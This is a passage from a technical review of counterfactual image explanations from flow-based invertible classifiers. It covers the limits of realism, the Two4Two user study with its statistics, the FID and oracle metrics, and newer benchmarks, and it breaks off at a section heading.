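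Hvilshøj and colleagues believe that networks with about 200 million parameters, instead of their 40 million, could remove the flaws. They point out that their digit networks, which were not limited by computing power, produced better images. But digits are also much simpler than faces, so this comparison does not show that network size caused the flaws.

### How far one can step

Even a well-trained flow produces realistic images only from the region of latent space that real images occupy. The length of the latent vector seems a natural way to check whether a step has left this region. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and a vector of 12,288 independent standard Gaussian entries has a length of about √12,288, or 111, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

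Adding a perpendicular step of length 10 to a typical vector changes its length to √(12,288 + 100), which is still about 111. The increase of 0.45 is smaller than the usual variation between vectors. But the vector's component in the direction of the step has gone from 0 to 10, and fewer than one Gaussian vector in 10²² would reach that far in any given direction. Such a step is therefore hard to detect from length, which depends almost entirely on the other 12,287 directions.

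A much better check is the vector's position along w, t = wᵀz/‖w‖. If the flow fits well, t should follow a standard Gaussian for real images, so their logits should have mean b and standard deviation ‖w‖. For example, if ‖w‖ = 2 and b = 0, nearly all real images have logits between −6 and 6. A target probability of 95% requires a logit of 2.94, which many real images reach, but a target of 99.9999% requires a logit of 13.8, or t = 6.9, where the flow would have had practically no real images to learn from. Comparing the target logit with the logits of training images provides the same check without assuming a Gaussian.

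With one Gaussian per class, an even more natural stopping point is to add the full difference between the class means, μ_q − μ_p. If the vectors of class p follow a Gaussian around μ_p, the shifted vectors follow the Gaussian around μ_q exactly. Reflecting each vector in the boundary has the same result. Both steps should therefore produce images as realistic as those the flow generates for the target class. ECINN's convincing step goes most of the way to α = 1, so it is close to the full shift when the averages match the class means.

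The Gaussian argument does not apply directly to the classifier of Sixt and colleagues, because it uses features from before the final Gaussian output. They instead measured how far the feature vector moves when one attribute of a rendered animal changes. Changing the leg positions moved it by 71 on average, at an angle of about 80 degrees to the weight vector w, so only about 12 of the 71 was along w. A counterfactual produces the same change in score by moving only that 12 along w, so its feature vector differs from that of a real rendering with moved legs. Whether the image is still realistic depends on how well the inverse works on vectors that did not occur in training.

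Zhai and colleagues encountered a similar problem when generating images. Training covers only as many vectors as there are training images, but the inverse network must decode vectors from anywhere in the Gaussian to generate new images. They found that adding more noise to the training images made the results much better. With pixel values from −1 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 gave the best images, whereas earlier flows commonly used 0.002. They suggest that the stronger noise helps by spreading the training data into the space around each image. It should help with decoding counterfactual vectors for the same reason, since they usually lie between the vectors of training images.

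### Why high density does not guarantee realism

A flow can compute the density of any image, but rejecting counterfactuals with a low density would probably not catch the step of length 10 either. The step lowers the Gaussian part of the log-density by ½ · 10² = 50, while this part varies among ordinary vectors with a standard deviation of 78. The determinant, which also contributes to the density, may or may not reveal the problem.

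Unusually high density can also suggest that an image is unrealistic. The Gaussian density is highest at the centre, but a vector of 12,288 entries drawn from the Gaussian practically never falls near it. Nalisnick and colleagues and Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows and similar models sometimes assign higher density to images unlike the training data than to images like it. Rejecting low-density images can then be worse than guessing at detecting images unlike the training data.

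One response is the typicality test, which rejects an image if its density is either too low or too high. Mackowiak and colleagues tried it on ImageNet photographs with artificial damage. The score in the table is the chance that the test ranks a random damaged photograph as more unusual than a random undamaged one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Damage | Score for the network with β = 2 |
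|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94.8% |
| Reduced contrast | 95.2% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 87.8% |
| JPEG compression | 51.2% |
| Changed brightness | 44.1% |
| Snow | 30.9% |

The test detected noise and blur reliably, but it ranked snowy pictures as more typical than undamaged ones. Ardizzone and colleagues found a similar weakness in their pure flow trained on CIFAR-10, which scored only 56% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from shrunken ImageNet photographs with similar pixel statistics but different subjects. The test should therefore detect noise in a counterfactual more easily than a clean but misplaced mouth.

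Mackowiak and colleagues cite several later scores that outperform the typicality test, but they kept the simpler test to see what the network could detect by itself. They also tried the test on adversarial attacks. These attacks had to change images about twice as much to fool their network as to fool ResNet-50. The test detected many of them, and in some cases it still worked reasonably well when the attack was designed to evade it. The generative loss therefore makes adversarial attacks harder but does not rule them out.

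### What flows can generate now

The networks in the counterfactual experiments date from a time when flows produced clearly worse images than other generative models. Zhai and colleagues narrowed the gap with TARFlow, which divides an image into patches and processes them with transformers, the type of network also used in language models. Each block of the flow computes

z_i = (x_i − m(x_<i)) ⊙ exp(−s(x_<i))

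where x_i is one patch and x_<i stands for all the patches before it. A transformer supplies the shift m and the scaling s. The inverse reconstructs the patches in order, so the earlier patches it needs are always available. Alternate blocks run through the patches in opposite directions, which allows every patch to influence every other.

Zhai and colleagues report that TARFlow was the first flow to match diffusion models in quality and diversity without help from another model. It was also the first to need fewer than 3 bits per value on 64 by 64 ImageNet images. *Normalizing Flow Maps*, from October 2026, still describes this family as the best flow design for image quality and scalability.

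Several successors apply the flow to compressed image codes instead of pixels. *STARFlow* (2025) does this to reach higher resolutions, and *Flowing Backwards* (2025) adds a training method that improves the features of the reverse pass. *SRC-Flow* (2026) compares such models on 256 by 256 ImageNet images using FID, which measures how closely generated images match real ones statistically (lower is better). TARFlow scored 4.69 and an improved version scored 3.32, both on pixels. STARFlow scored 2.40 and SRC-Flow scored 1.65, both on compressed codes.

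These numbers are better than the flows would achieve for counterfactuals, because they rely on guidance. Guidance pushes the inverse pass away from what the network would generate without a class label. The resulting image looks better, but the ordinary forward pass no longer recovers the vector it came from, so the image's score is no longer exact. Without guidance, SRC-Flow's FID was 8.40, which it reports as the best for a flow. For a small TARFlow on compressed codes, *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (2025) reports an FID of 59.43 without guidance and 10.89 with it.

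Compressed codes cause a similar problem. A 256 by 256 colour photograph has 196,608 values, but the code used in *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* has only 4,096. The flow between the code and the latent vector is invertible, but the compression is not, so decoding a changed code into an image and encoding it again may give a slightly different code, and therefore a different score. The versions that work directly on pixels, used without guidance or the cleaning step that removes the training noise, are more suitable for exact counterfactuals.

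Such a flow would also need a classifier. TARFlow can generate images of a chosen class by giving the label to the transformers in every block, but all classes share the same Gaussian. It therefore has no class means to step between and no weight vector to follow. One could add a linear classifier on z and train it together with the flow, as Sixt and colleagues did, but this would again require choosing how much accuracy to give up for better images. The ImageNet results of Mackowiak and colleagues are a poor guide to that trade-off because they come from the older coupling-layer design.

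## Whether only the features the classifier uses change

A realistic counterfactual image can still mislead people if it changes attributes that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier recognises lipstick by the lips alone, but its counterfactuals also darken the eyes. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the eyes matter. An attribute is relevant to a classifier if changing it alone changes the score. Ideally, a counterfactual changes only relevant attributes.

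For Hvilshøj and colleagues, the main challenge for any counterfactual method is to change only the features the classifier uses. They describe these as "input features that affect the predicted outcome, i.e., class-dependent features", but a feature can depend on the class without affecting the prediction. In photographs labelled "lipstick", for example, eye makeup depends on the class because many people wear both. A classifier trained on those photographs may or may not use eye makeup.

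It is hard to change one attribute of a photograph and keep everything else the same. Sixt and colleagues avoided this problem by rendering their images with a program, Two4Two, that controls each attribute separately.

### Animals with planted biases

Two4Two's animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each have four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended, and the other can slide along the spine, with its position given by a number from 0 to 1. A Peeky has a value of at most 0.52, with the legs mostly moved inwards, and a Stretchy has a value of at least 0.48, with the legs mostly moved outwards. Between 0.48 and 0.52, the animal is equally likely to be either.

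The program also sets the animal's colour (from red to blue), the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres), the background colour, the animal's position in the picture, how much it bends, and three rotation angles (yaw, pitch and roll).

Sixt and colleagues built two biases into the training images, one in block shape and one in colour. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks, and clear Stretchies had mostly round ones. When the legs were ambiguous, the block shape was random, so it gave no information beyond what the legs showed. Among these ambiguous animals, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, but this link between colour and class weakened as the legs became clearer. The remaining attributes were unrelated to the class.

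Learning colour could help the network classify the ambiguous cases. If leg positions are spread evenly over each animal's range, about 8% of the animals fall in the overlap, and a classifier that used only leg position could get at most about 96% of the images right.

### How much each attribute matters to the classifier

A network trained on biased images doesn't necessarily learn the bias. To find out what the network had learned, Sixt and colleagues rendered pairs of images that differed only in one randomly resampled attribute and compared its logits for the two images.

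| Attribute | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.68% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.08% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.92% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.64% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Pitch | 3.50% | 0.627 | 0.000 |
| Yaw | 3.48% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Background | 2.64% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

The legs matter most by far. A new leg position drawn from the whole range belongs to the other animal about half the time, so even a classifier that relied entirely on the legs would flip only about 50% of its predictions.

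The comparison between shape and the unrelated attributes is less clear. Changing the shape flips barely more predictions than bending the animal, and typically changes the logit slightly less. The difference appears only in the last column, R², which is the share of the variation in logit changes that a straight-line fit to the attribute changes explains. Rounder blocks tend to push the logit towards Stretchy, whereas a new background pushes it up or down unpredictably. Sixt and colleagues therefore treat shape as relevant and background as irrelevant, even though changing either alone changes the logit.

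An R² near zero does not rule out a systematic effect. If bending made the legs harder to see, it might move both positive and negative logits towards zero, which a straight-line fit would not detect. A straight line is also poorly suited to yaw because yaw covers a full circle, so its smallest and largest values describe the same view.

### What changes along the weight vector

To measure how much the counterfactuals changed each attribute, Sixt and colleagues trained an observer network, a small convolutional network called MobileNetV2, to read the attributes from an image. Its training images had no biases, so it could not learn to infer shape from the legs. For each starting image, they generated a row of counterfactuals along w that spanned 99% of the distribution of logits. They took the difference between the observer's highest and lowest readings of an attribute in each row and averaged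 it over the rows.

The attributes have different ranges, so the raw changes are not directly comparable. Leg position, shape and colour run from 0 to 1, but pitch runs from −π/6 to π/6. The last column of the table gives each change divided by the width of the attribute's range.

| Attribute | Average change | Width of range | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 0.662 | 1 | 66% |
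| Block shape | 0.624 | 1 | 62% |
| Colour | 0.440 | 1 | 44% |
| Pitch | 0.186 | 1.05 | 18% |
| Horizontal position | 0.105 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Vertical position | 0.103 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Bending | 0.059 | 0.63 | 9% |
| Background | 0.045 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Yaw | 0.102 | 6.28 | 2% |
| Roll | 0.003 | 1.57 | 0.2% |

This conversion assumes that the observer outputs angles in radians. Its mean squared error for roll supports that assumption, because the error was 0.00056, which is also the variance of roll in the dataset in radians. But an observer that always predicted the average roll would do equally well, so the tiny change in the last row is no evidence that roll stayed the same.

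The observer estimated the other attributes much more accurately, but even small errors inflate the difference between the highest and lowest readings in a row. Its typical error for the background was 0.011. If the errors were independent, they alone would produce an average difference of about 0.03 across a row of ten images, compared with the reported 0.045. Errors on similar images are probably similar, which would reduce this effect. The background did change visibly in some rows, enough to mislead some participants in the user study.

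Relative to its range, pitch changed more than three times as much as the background, and about twice as much as error would explain by the same calculation. The counterfactuals therefore also changed attributes unrelated to the class, although the three attributes with planted links to the class changed most.

### Why shape can change more than colour

The observer saw a larger change in shape than in colour, although the classifier relies more on colour. This makes sense if a step along w changes attributes that occur together in the training images, not only those the classifier uses.

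A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that the input is a list of attributes a following a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and that the classifier's logit is vᵀa plus a constant. Let the flow be a matrix B that turns the attributes into a standard Gaussian, so that BΣBᵀ is the identity matrix. The weight vector in latent space is then w = B⁻ᵀv, where B⁻ᵀ is the transpose of B⁻¹. Running a step along w backwards gives

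a′ = B⁻¹(Ba + αB⁻ᵀv) = a + αΣv

Each entry of Σv is the covariance between one attribute and the logit in the training data. Each attribute therefore changes in proportion to this covariance, not to its weight in v.

For example, let two attributes have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. If the classifier uses only the first, v = (1, 0) and Σv = (1, 0.8), so the counterfactual changes the second attribute almost as much as the first. The counterfactual can also miss an attribute the classifier uses. If v = (1, −0.8), the classifier uses both attributes, but Σv = (0.36, 0), so the counterfactual changes only the first.

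Sixt and colleagues' network is not linear, and its classifier uses features that need not follow a Gaussian, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly. But it is a plausible explanation of the result. Leg position largely determines the logit, and shape varies with leg position over most of the range, while colour does so only in and around the narrow ambiguous range. One could test this explanation by computing each attribute's covariance with the logit and comparing it with the changes the observer measured.

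### The angle between an attribute and the weight vector

Sixt and colleagues also measured how the feature vector moves when a single attribute changes. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the average lengths and angles.

| Attribute changed | Length of the movement | Angle to w | Part along w | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 70.8 | 79.9° | 12.4 | 3% |
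| Colour | 53.8 | 85.3° | 4.4 | 0.7% |
| Block shape | 66.9 | 88.5° | 1.8 | 0.07% |
| Background | 60.3 | 89.7° | 0.3 | 0.003% |

The share of squared length along w is the squared cosine of the angle. For the legs, this is cos²(79.9°) = 0.175², or about 0.03. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, a random direction almost always makes an angle between 88 and 92 degrees with w, so the legs direction is more closely aligned with w than a random one would be, and moving the legs has a clear effect on the score.

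The other 97% of the squared length lies in directions that the linear classifier ignores. An invertible network has to record every detail of the picture, including which parts of the background the legs now cover, and most of these details don't affect the class.

Moving the legs gives a different feature vector from a step along w that changes the score by the same amount. The step is therefore not an edit of the legs alone, and the image it produces may change in other ways too. These angles also depend on the choice of features, since rescaling the features can change the angles without changing any prediction.

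To show the effect of a single attribute, one could step along the average movement d for that attribute instead of w. The change in score would still be exact. Computing d requires pairs of images that differ only in the chosen attribute, which are easy to render but hard to obtain as photographs.

### Lipstick or makeup in general

The same uncertainty affects an interpretation in the ECINN paper. Hvilshøj and colleagues turned their counterfactuals into heatmaps by subtracting the original image from each one:

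h = x′ − x

A large value marks a pixel that changed a lot. They did this for four classifiers, trained to detect smiles, high cheekbones, lipstick and heavy makeup. For the face they show, the lipstick classifier's counterfactual changed the whole face, and its heatmap was almost the same as the makeup classifier's, apart from the sign. The heatmaps for smiles and high cheekbones were also similar to each other. They conclude that the lipstick classifier had learned to detect makeup as a whole.

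Alternatively, the classifier may use only the lips, and the network may change the rest of the face because lipstick and other makeup usually occur together. With a linear flow and one Gaussian for each class, the step between the class means adds a multiple of the difference between the average images with and without lipstick. That difference includes eye makeup whether or not the classifier uses it. Hvilshøj and colleagues note that the two labels almost certainly correlate, but we would expect that under either explanation.

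The FakeMNIST test cannot show whether the counterfactuals change only the features the classifier uses. Only the white dot was related to the label in that dataset, so no other attribute could change along with it.

Hvilshøj and colleagues also tried four other heatmap methods, which use gradients or similar calculations to measure how sensitive the classifier is to each pixel, but the results on the invertible networks were too noisy to interpret. They suspect this is because the main path through these networks has no ReLUs. The same methods gave cleaner heatmaps on Inception-V3, and these partly matched the areas in ECINN's heatmaps. But Inception-V3 is a different classifier and may have learned to use different features.

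A more direct experiment would combine the original photograph with its counterfactual. One version would take only the lips from the counterfactual, another would take everything except the lips, and both would be run through the lipstick classifier. For example, the complete counterfactual might raise the logit by 6. If the lips alone raise it by nearly 6 and the rest of the face by almost nothing, the classifier relies on the lips. If the rest of the face also raises it substantially, the classifier responds to makeup in general. One would need to repeat this on many faces, blending the edges carefully because a visible seam could also affect the logit.

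### Why common metrics favour adversarial perturbations

Most photographs don't come with a list of attributes, so researchers usually evaluate counterfactuals with automatic metrics. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj and colleagues checked whether these metrics separate good counterfactuals from bad ones. Their examples were Wachter's search, which makes small, often meaningless changes, and ECINN, which makes larger, more realistic ones. They expected Van Looveren and Klaise's method to fall in between, but its images mostly looked no better than those from Wachter's search.

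Four of the metrics are better when lower:

- The elastic net distance is the measure of pixel change used earlier for FakeMNIST.
- IM1 uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. It divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the target class by that of one trained on the original class.
- IM2 compares the reconstruction from the target class's autoencoder with that from an autoencoder trained on all classes, and divides the squared difference by the sum of the absolute pixel values.
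- FID compares the statistics of two sets of images. A network converts each image into a list of features, and one computes the mean m and covariance matrix C of these features for each set:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2√(C₁C₂))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID normally uses the features of Inception-V3, but Hvilshøj and colleagues used a smaller network because their images were small. The oracle score in the table is the previously reported agreement with a second classifier.

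| Dataset and method | Elastic net distance | IM1 | 100 · IM2 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Wachter and colleagues | 16.07 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.23 | 73.38% |
| MNIST, Van Looveren and Klaise | 42.76 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.43 | 37.71% |
| MNIST, ECINN | 99.17 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.73 | 93.13% |
| Faces, Wachter and colleagues | 147.04 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.59 | 82.82% |
| Faces, Van Looveren and Klaise | 344.02 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.08 | 32.84% |
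| Faces, ECINN | 684.26 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.35 | 89.91% |

An adversarial perturbation changes the image so little that it does well on the distance and can also do well on FID. Returning the original images unchanged would give a perfect FID of zero. On MNIST, Wachter's search got a better FID than ECINN, although people could recognise the target digit more easily in ECINN's images. On faces, FID matched the visual impression.

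IM1 and IM2 worked on MNIST but hardly distinguished the methods on faces, probably because an autoencoder trained on faces with makeup can also reconstruct faces without it. IM2 can also give a better score to an image with little in it. In one example, an almost black image scored better than a legible 8.

On FakeMNIST, ECINN scored best on all these metrics, with an FID of 0.12 compared with 252.5 for Wachter's search. But the correct change in this dataset only moves a dot, so a small change and a good one are nearly the same.

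Papers from 2025 report similar problems. Chowdhury and colleagues found that total pixel difference, FID and LPIPS (a measure of perceptual similarity) ranked methods similarly, and that adversarial examples can score well on all three. They therefore blur each counterfactual and check whether it keeps its new label. Blurring removes fine adversarial noise, but it could also remove a legitimate change in texture. Because counterfactuals share most of their pixels with the originals, *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* splits the set of images in half and computes FID between the originals in one half and the counterfactuals from the other, so that no counterfactual is compared with its own original.

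### Checking with other classifiers

Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed two metrics based on the assumption that an adversarial perturbation made for one classifier will usually not work on another. One is the oracle score. The other, the Label Variation Score, uses a separate classifier for each available label, such as makeup, lipstick and smiling. For each label, it measures how much that classifier's prediction p on the original differs from its prediction q on the counterfactual, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

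JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the probability of makeup rises from 10% to 90%, the score is 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69. If the probability of smiling rises from 10% to 12%, the score is 0.0005. Averaging over many images gives one score per label.

When ECINN changed makeup on faces, the scores were high for makeup, lipstick and attractiveness but low for smiling and high cheekbones. Van Looveren and Klaise's method affected all the labels less, which suggests that its changes were specific to the original classifier. Hvilshøj and colleagues accept a change in lipstick because lipstick is part of makeup, and let people decide which changes are acceptable for other labels.

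These scores measure what changed in the image, not what the original classifier used. A high lipstick score could mean that the makeup classifier relies on the lips, or only that the network changes lipstick along with other makeup. The separate lipstick classifier might also respond to eye makeup, because the two occur together in its training photographs. Sixt and colleagues avoided that problem by training their observer on images without such correlations.

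The oracle score also depends on the second classifier. Hvilshøj and colleagues trained new classifiers for MNIST images with pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of −0.5 to 0.5, and evaluated the same counterfactuals again. ECINN's score fell from 93% to 92%, while the score for Wachter's search fell from 73% to 48%, so comparing scores from different papers would be risky. Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of realism, such as FID, together with one of their new scores.

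### Newer benchmarks

Recent benchmarks give less weight to FID and more to whether a counterfactual helps people find a classifier's mistakes. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a crude image that reveals what the classifier uses is better than a polished one that does not. They tested four diffusion-based counterfactual methods, including their own, SCE.

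One test added a small copyright tag to photographs, mostly of smiling faces, so that the smile classifier could learn to use the tag. A second classifier, trained to imitate the first, served as a check for adversarial changes. The test also measured gain, the share of the classifier's errors that disappears after retraining with the counterfactuals. For the retraining, a simulated user who knew the correct labels identified counterfactuals that changed the prediction but not the actual smile. These images were added to the training data with their correct labels, and the classifier was evaluated on images where the tag no longer correlated with smiling.

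| Method | Predictions flipped | Flips that also worked on the second classifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME flipped nearly as many predictions as SCE, but most of those flips did not occur on the second classifier, and retraining with DiME's images hardly helped. These results support Hvilshøj and colleagues' argument for checking counterfactuals with another classifier.

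A follow-up by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, shows that this check is not enough, because some adversarial patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data. A pattern that also fooled the networks that measure attributes could score well on those metrics too. Hvilshøj and colleagues had mentioned this possibility for the oracle score, but in their experiments the score still favoured realistic images.

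The 2026 benchmark also tests DAE, a method that takes a step perpendicular to the decision boundary, like αw. DAE takes this step in the feature space of a diffusion autoencoder, which uses a diffusion model to turn the features back into an image. The classifier predicts whether a person is blond, but in 98% of its training images, the person's sex also predicted the label. DAE's counterfactuals changed hair colour, sex and makeup together.

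DiDAE, the paper's own method, moves the features along one direction at a time, such as the one for hair colour or sex. The sparsity score in this table is 100% if a counterfactual changes only one of two measured attributes, blondness and maleness, and 0% if it changes both equally. Diversity measures how differently two counterfactuals of the same image change those attributes.

| Method | Flips on both classifiers | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
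|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 53.6% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| SCE | 96.5% | 29.5% | 22.8% | 23.4% |
| DiDAE | 58.9% | 61.1% | 71.8% | 35.5% |

This classifier relies on both hair colour and sex, so DAE's mixed changes are not necessarily wrong. But a single image that changes both cannot show how much each contributes. The benchmark includes no invertible classifier, so it doesn't measure how strongly a step along w would mix attributes in such a classifier. The exact inverse would not prevent mixing, as the Two4Two results illustrate.

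SCE flipped far more predictions than DiDAE on both classifiers, but its gain was lower, and it often painted masks or textures onto faces. An adversarial pattern may fool two classifiers without helping either of them learn anything about hair, so Bender and colleagues trust gain more than the other scores. They leave out FID and pixel distances.

The comparison somewhat favors DiDAE on sparsity and diversity, because the network that measured blondness and maleness learned from the same labels that DiDAE used to find its directions. Gain doesn't depend on that network's measurements in the same way, but it is also an incomplete test. Bender and colleagues note that a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset, and that gain depends on who judges the images.

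It is also unclear how well automatic metrics reflect people's opinions. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found mostly weak correlations between standard metrics and people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, and these correlations varied considerably across the three datasets tested. Using more metrics did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings, so reporting several, as Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend, may still not show which explanations people find helpful.

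## What people learn from the counterfactual images

The most direct way to test whether counterfactual images explain a classifier is to show them to people and ask what the classifier relies on. Sixt and colleagues did this with their block-built animals, for which they knew the answer. They compared the counterfactuals with a much simpler method, showing people ordinary images sorted by score. People often find biases just by looking at a system's outputs, as Twitter users did when they noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white people over people of colour.

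### The task and the three conditions

Participants judged five attributes: the position of the legs, the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks, the background, and the animal's posture (rotation or bending). They marked each one "relevant" or "irrelevant" and wrote a short justification. Sixt and colleagues had fixed the correct answers before collecting any data. Legs, colour and shape counted as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. Random guessing would get 50% right on average.

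Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, always with 50 images. The baseline was a grid of different animals, with ten rows and five columns. The images were sorted by logit into columns labelled from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other.

The counterfactual grid had the same layout, but each row showed a single animal, altered along the weight vector to reach each column's score. Participants did not see the original image used to generate each row.

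The third kind used automatically discovered concepts. A concept is a recurring pattern in the activity of one of the network's layers. Participants saw images with the matching regions highlighted. The method found ten concepts, and the study used the five that correlated most with the logit. Even these correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.34.

In early trials, people approved of the classifier even when they knew it was biased. Asking whether it was fit for use might seem more realistic, but the answers would not reliably show whether people had noticed the bias.

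### The pilot, recruitment and exclusions

Sixt and colleagues first tested the baseline alone, to see whether it left room for other methods to improve on it. They tested it on 50 people and analysed the answers of 43. Of these, 86% recognised that the legs mattered, but 49% recognised that colour did. Shape, at 74%, was not significantly harder to recognise than the legs. Overall accuracy was 73%, which left room for improvement.

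The main study had 240 participants, 80 for each kind of explanation, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Participants had to be fluent in English and hold an academic degree. They earned £11.45 an hour on average, including a bonus of 40 pence for each correct answer. Three short videos introduced the animals, machine learning and the assigned type of explanation, using examples with different biases from those in the study.

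The study replaced 145 participants who had failed a comprehension test twice, skipped a video, run out of time or withdrawn. Two annotators then read the written justifications of the 240 people who had finished. They removed 48 for copied answers or serious misunderstandings, which left 192 for the analysis.

The annotators removed 18 people who had seen counterfactuals and 21 who had seen concepts, but only 9 who had seen the baseline. The published accuracies leave these people out. If most of them would have scored badly, removing twice as many from the counterfactual group as from the baseline group made the counterfactuals look better by comparison. The higher number of misunderstandings may also be a sign that the counterfactual grid was harder to read.

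### The results

| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Baseline (71 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | – | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

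The paper's text gives 31.7% for concepts overall, but the five attribute scores average 32.2%, as its table has it.

Sixt and colleagues predicted that counterfactuals would beat the baseline. People who saw counterfactuals answered an average of 4.2 of the five questions correctly, compared with 4.0 for people who saw the baseline. The difference was not significant (P = 0.441).

That doesn't prove that the two methods work equally well. If each person's five answers were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 2 percentage points in favour of the baseline to 9 in favour of the counterfactuals. The baseline's own accuracy also rose from 73% in the pilot to 81% in the main study, which is twice the gap between the two methods. The study therefore rules out a large overall advantage for counterfactuals on this task, but they could still have a modest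 one.

The attribute scores differ more clearly. Participants did better with counterfactuals on legs and colour and worse on background, with no significant difference on shape or posture. These comparisons were not preregistered, so they are weaker evidence than the overall test. Sixt and colleagues did correct them for eight tests in total, and the corrected P-value was 0.033 for both colour and background.

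The reported P < 0.001 for the legs seems too low. All 62 people in one group and 61 of the 71 in the other answered correctly, and Fisher's exact test on those counts gives about 0.002 before any correction. The difference would still be significant after correcting for eight tests.

Participants shown Concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute, so the highlighted pictures must have misled them. For example, 48 of the 59 participants called the background relevant. An animal's colour and shape occupy the same region, so highlighting that region cannot show which of the two matters. One participant expected only the legs and the adjoining blocks to be highlighted if the legs were relevant, but found at least the whole animal highlighted in every image.

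### Why colour was easier and the background harder

The written answers help explain the improvement on colour. Many people expected every image to fit a rule, so they concluded that colour was irrelevant when they saw both blue and red animals of each kind. Most of them missed the colour bias, whichever explanation they saw. Others looked for tendencies and accepted exceptions.

The baseline grid contains many exceptions, because each image shows a different animal and colour was related to the class only when the legs were ambiguous. In a row of counterfactuals, the same animal changes colour as its score changes, so a viewer can follow the change without comparing animals that also differ in posture and background.

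The same property explains the errors about the background. The background's colour also changed slightly along some rows, and a viewer can follow that change just as easily. Of the 62 people who saw counterfactuals, 29 wrote that the background did not change and called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change; 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant, and the other 9 thought the change was too subtle to matter.

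Only 13 people in this group got the background wrong, so those 12 account for nearly all the errors. They correctly noticed a change in the images and assumed, as the method encourages, that the classifier relied on whatever changed. More training in reading the images would not have helped them much unless it taught them to ignore small changes, and that rule would fail for a classifier that responds strongly to something small, such as the white dot in FakeMNIST.

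### Whether the background is really irrelevant

Arguably, these 12 people were right, since changing the background alone did flip a few of the classifier's predictions. Participants were asked how relevant each attribute was "for the system", which doesn't exclude an attribute with a small, erratic influence.

One could argue that background colour is "irrelevant" because its influence has no consistent direction, so no rule such as "red backgrounds suggest Stretchy" describes the classifier. But a row of counterfactuals in which the background gradually changes colour suggests such a rule. Viewers who believed it would be wrong, even if they could defend answering "relevant".

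The near-tie between the counterfactuals and the baseline, a gap of 4 points, depends on treating the background as strictly irrelevant. Leaving the background question out raises accuracy with counterfactuals to 85.9% and lowers the baseline's to 77.1%. Counting "relevant" as the correct answer to it would give 72.9% and 62.5%. Either way, the counterfactuals lead by about 9 or 10 points. One shouldn't adopt either scoring now, because that would mean changing the rules after seeing the results.

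Posture raises the same problem, but it doesn't affect the comparison. About 29% of people in each group called it relevant, so reversing the correct answer would lower both groups' scores by nearly the same amount.

A scale from "not at all" to "very relevant" would have avoided some of these difficulties. With only two answers, a person who thought the background mattered slightly had to either overstate its relevance or deny it. The binary answers also don't show how confident people were, and 71 participants wrote that they were unsure.

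### How far the results apply

All 240 people judged the same network, trained on one dataset with one set of biases. Testing more people would make the accuracies for this network more precise, but could not show whether another network's counterfactuals would reveal more. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that other biases might be easier or harder to see. For instance, if the classifier had relied on background colour, the baseline might have revealed it immediately.

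They expect a method that performs poorly on their animals to also perform poorly on real photographs with overlapping features. This seems reasonable for the concept method, which struggled because colour and shape overlap, as they do in faces, but it is less clear for counterfactuals. Photographs contain many more attributes that could change slightly along a row, but people also know what faces look like and might notice an unexpected change in a face sooner than in an unfamiliar animal.

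The participants were not specialists, and they had to rely on a fixed set of pictures. An engineer who suspected that the background affected the classifier's score could change only the background and check. The study measures what a careful layperson with a few minutes of training can learn from such pictures.

Sixt and colleagues published their images, network, videos and questionnaire, and estimated that repeating the study with one method and the baseline would cost about £1,400. Even so, there seems to be no published replication as of October 2026.

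### Later studies with other generators

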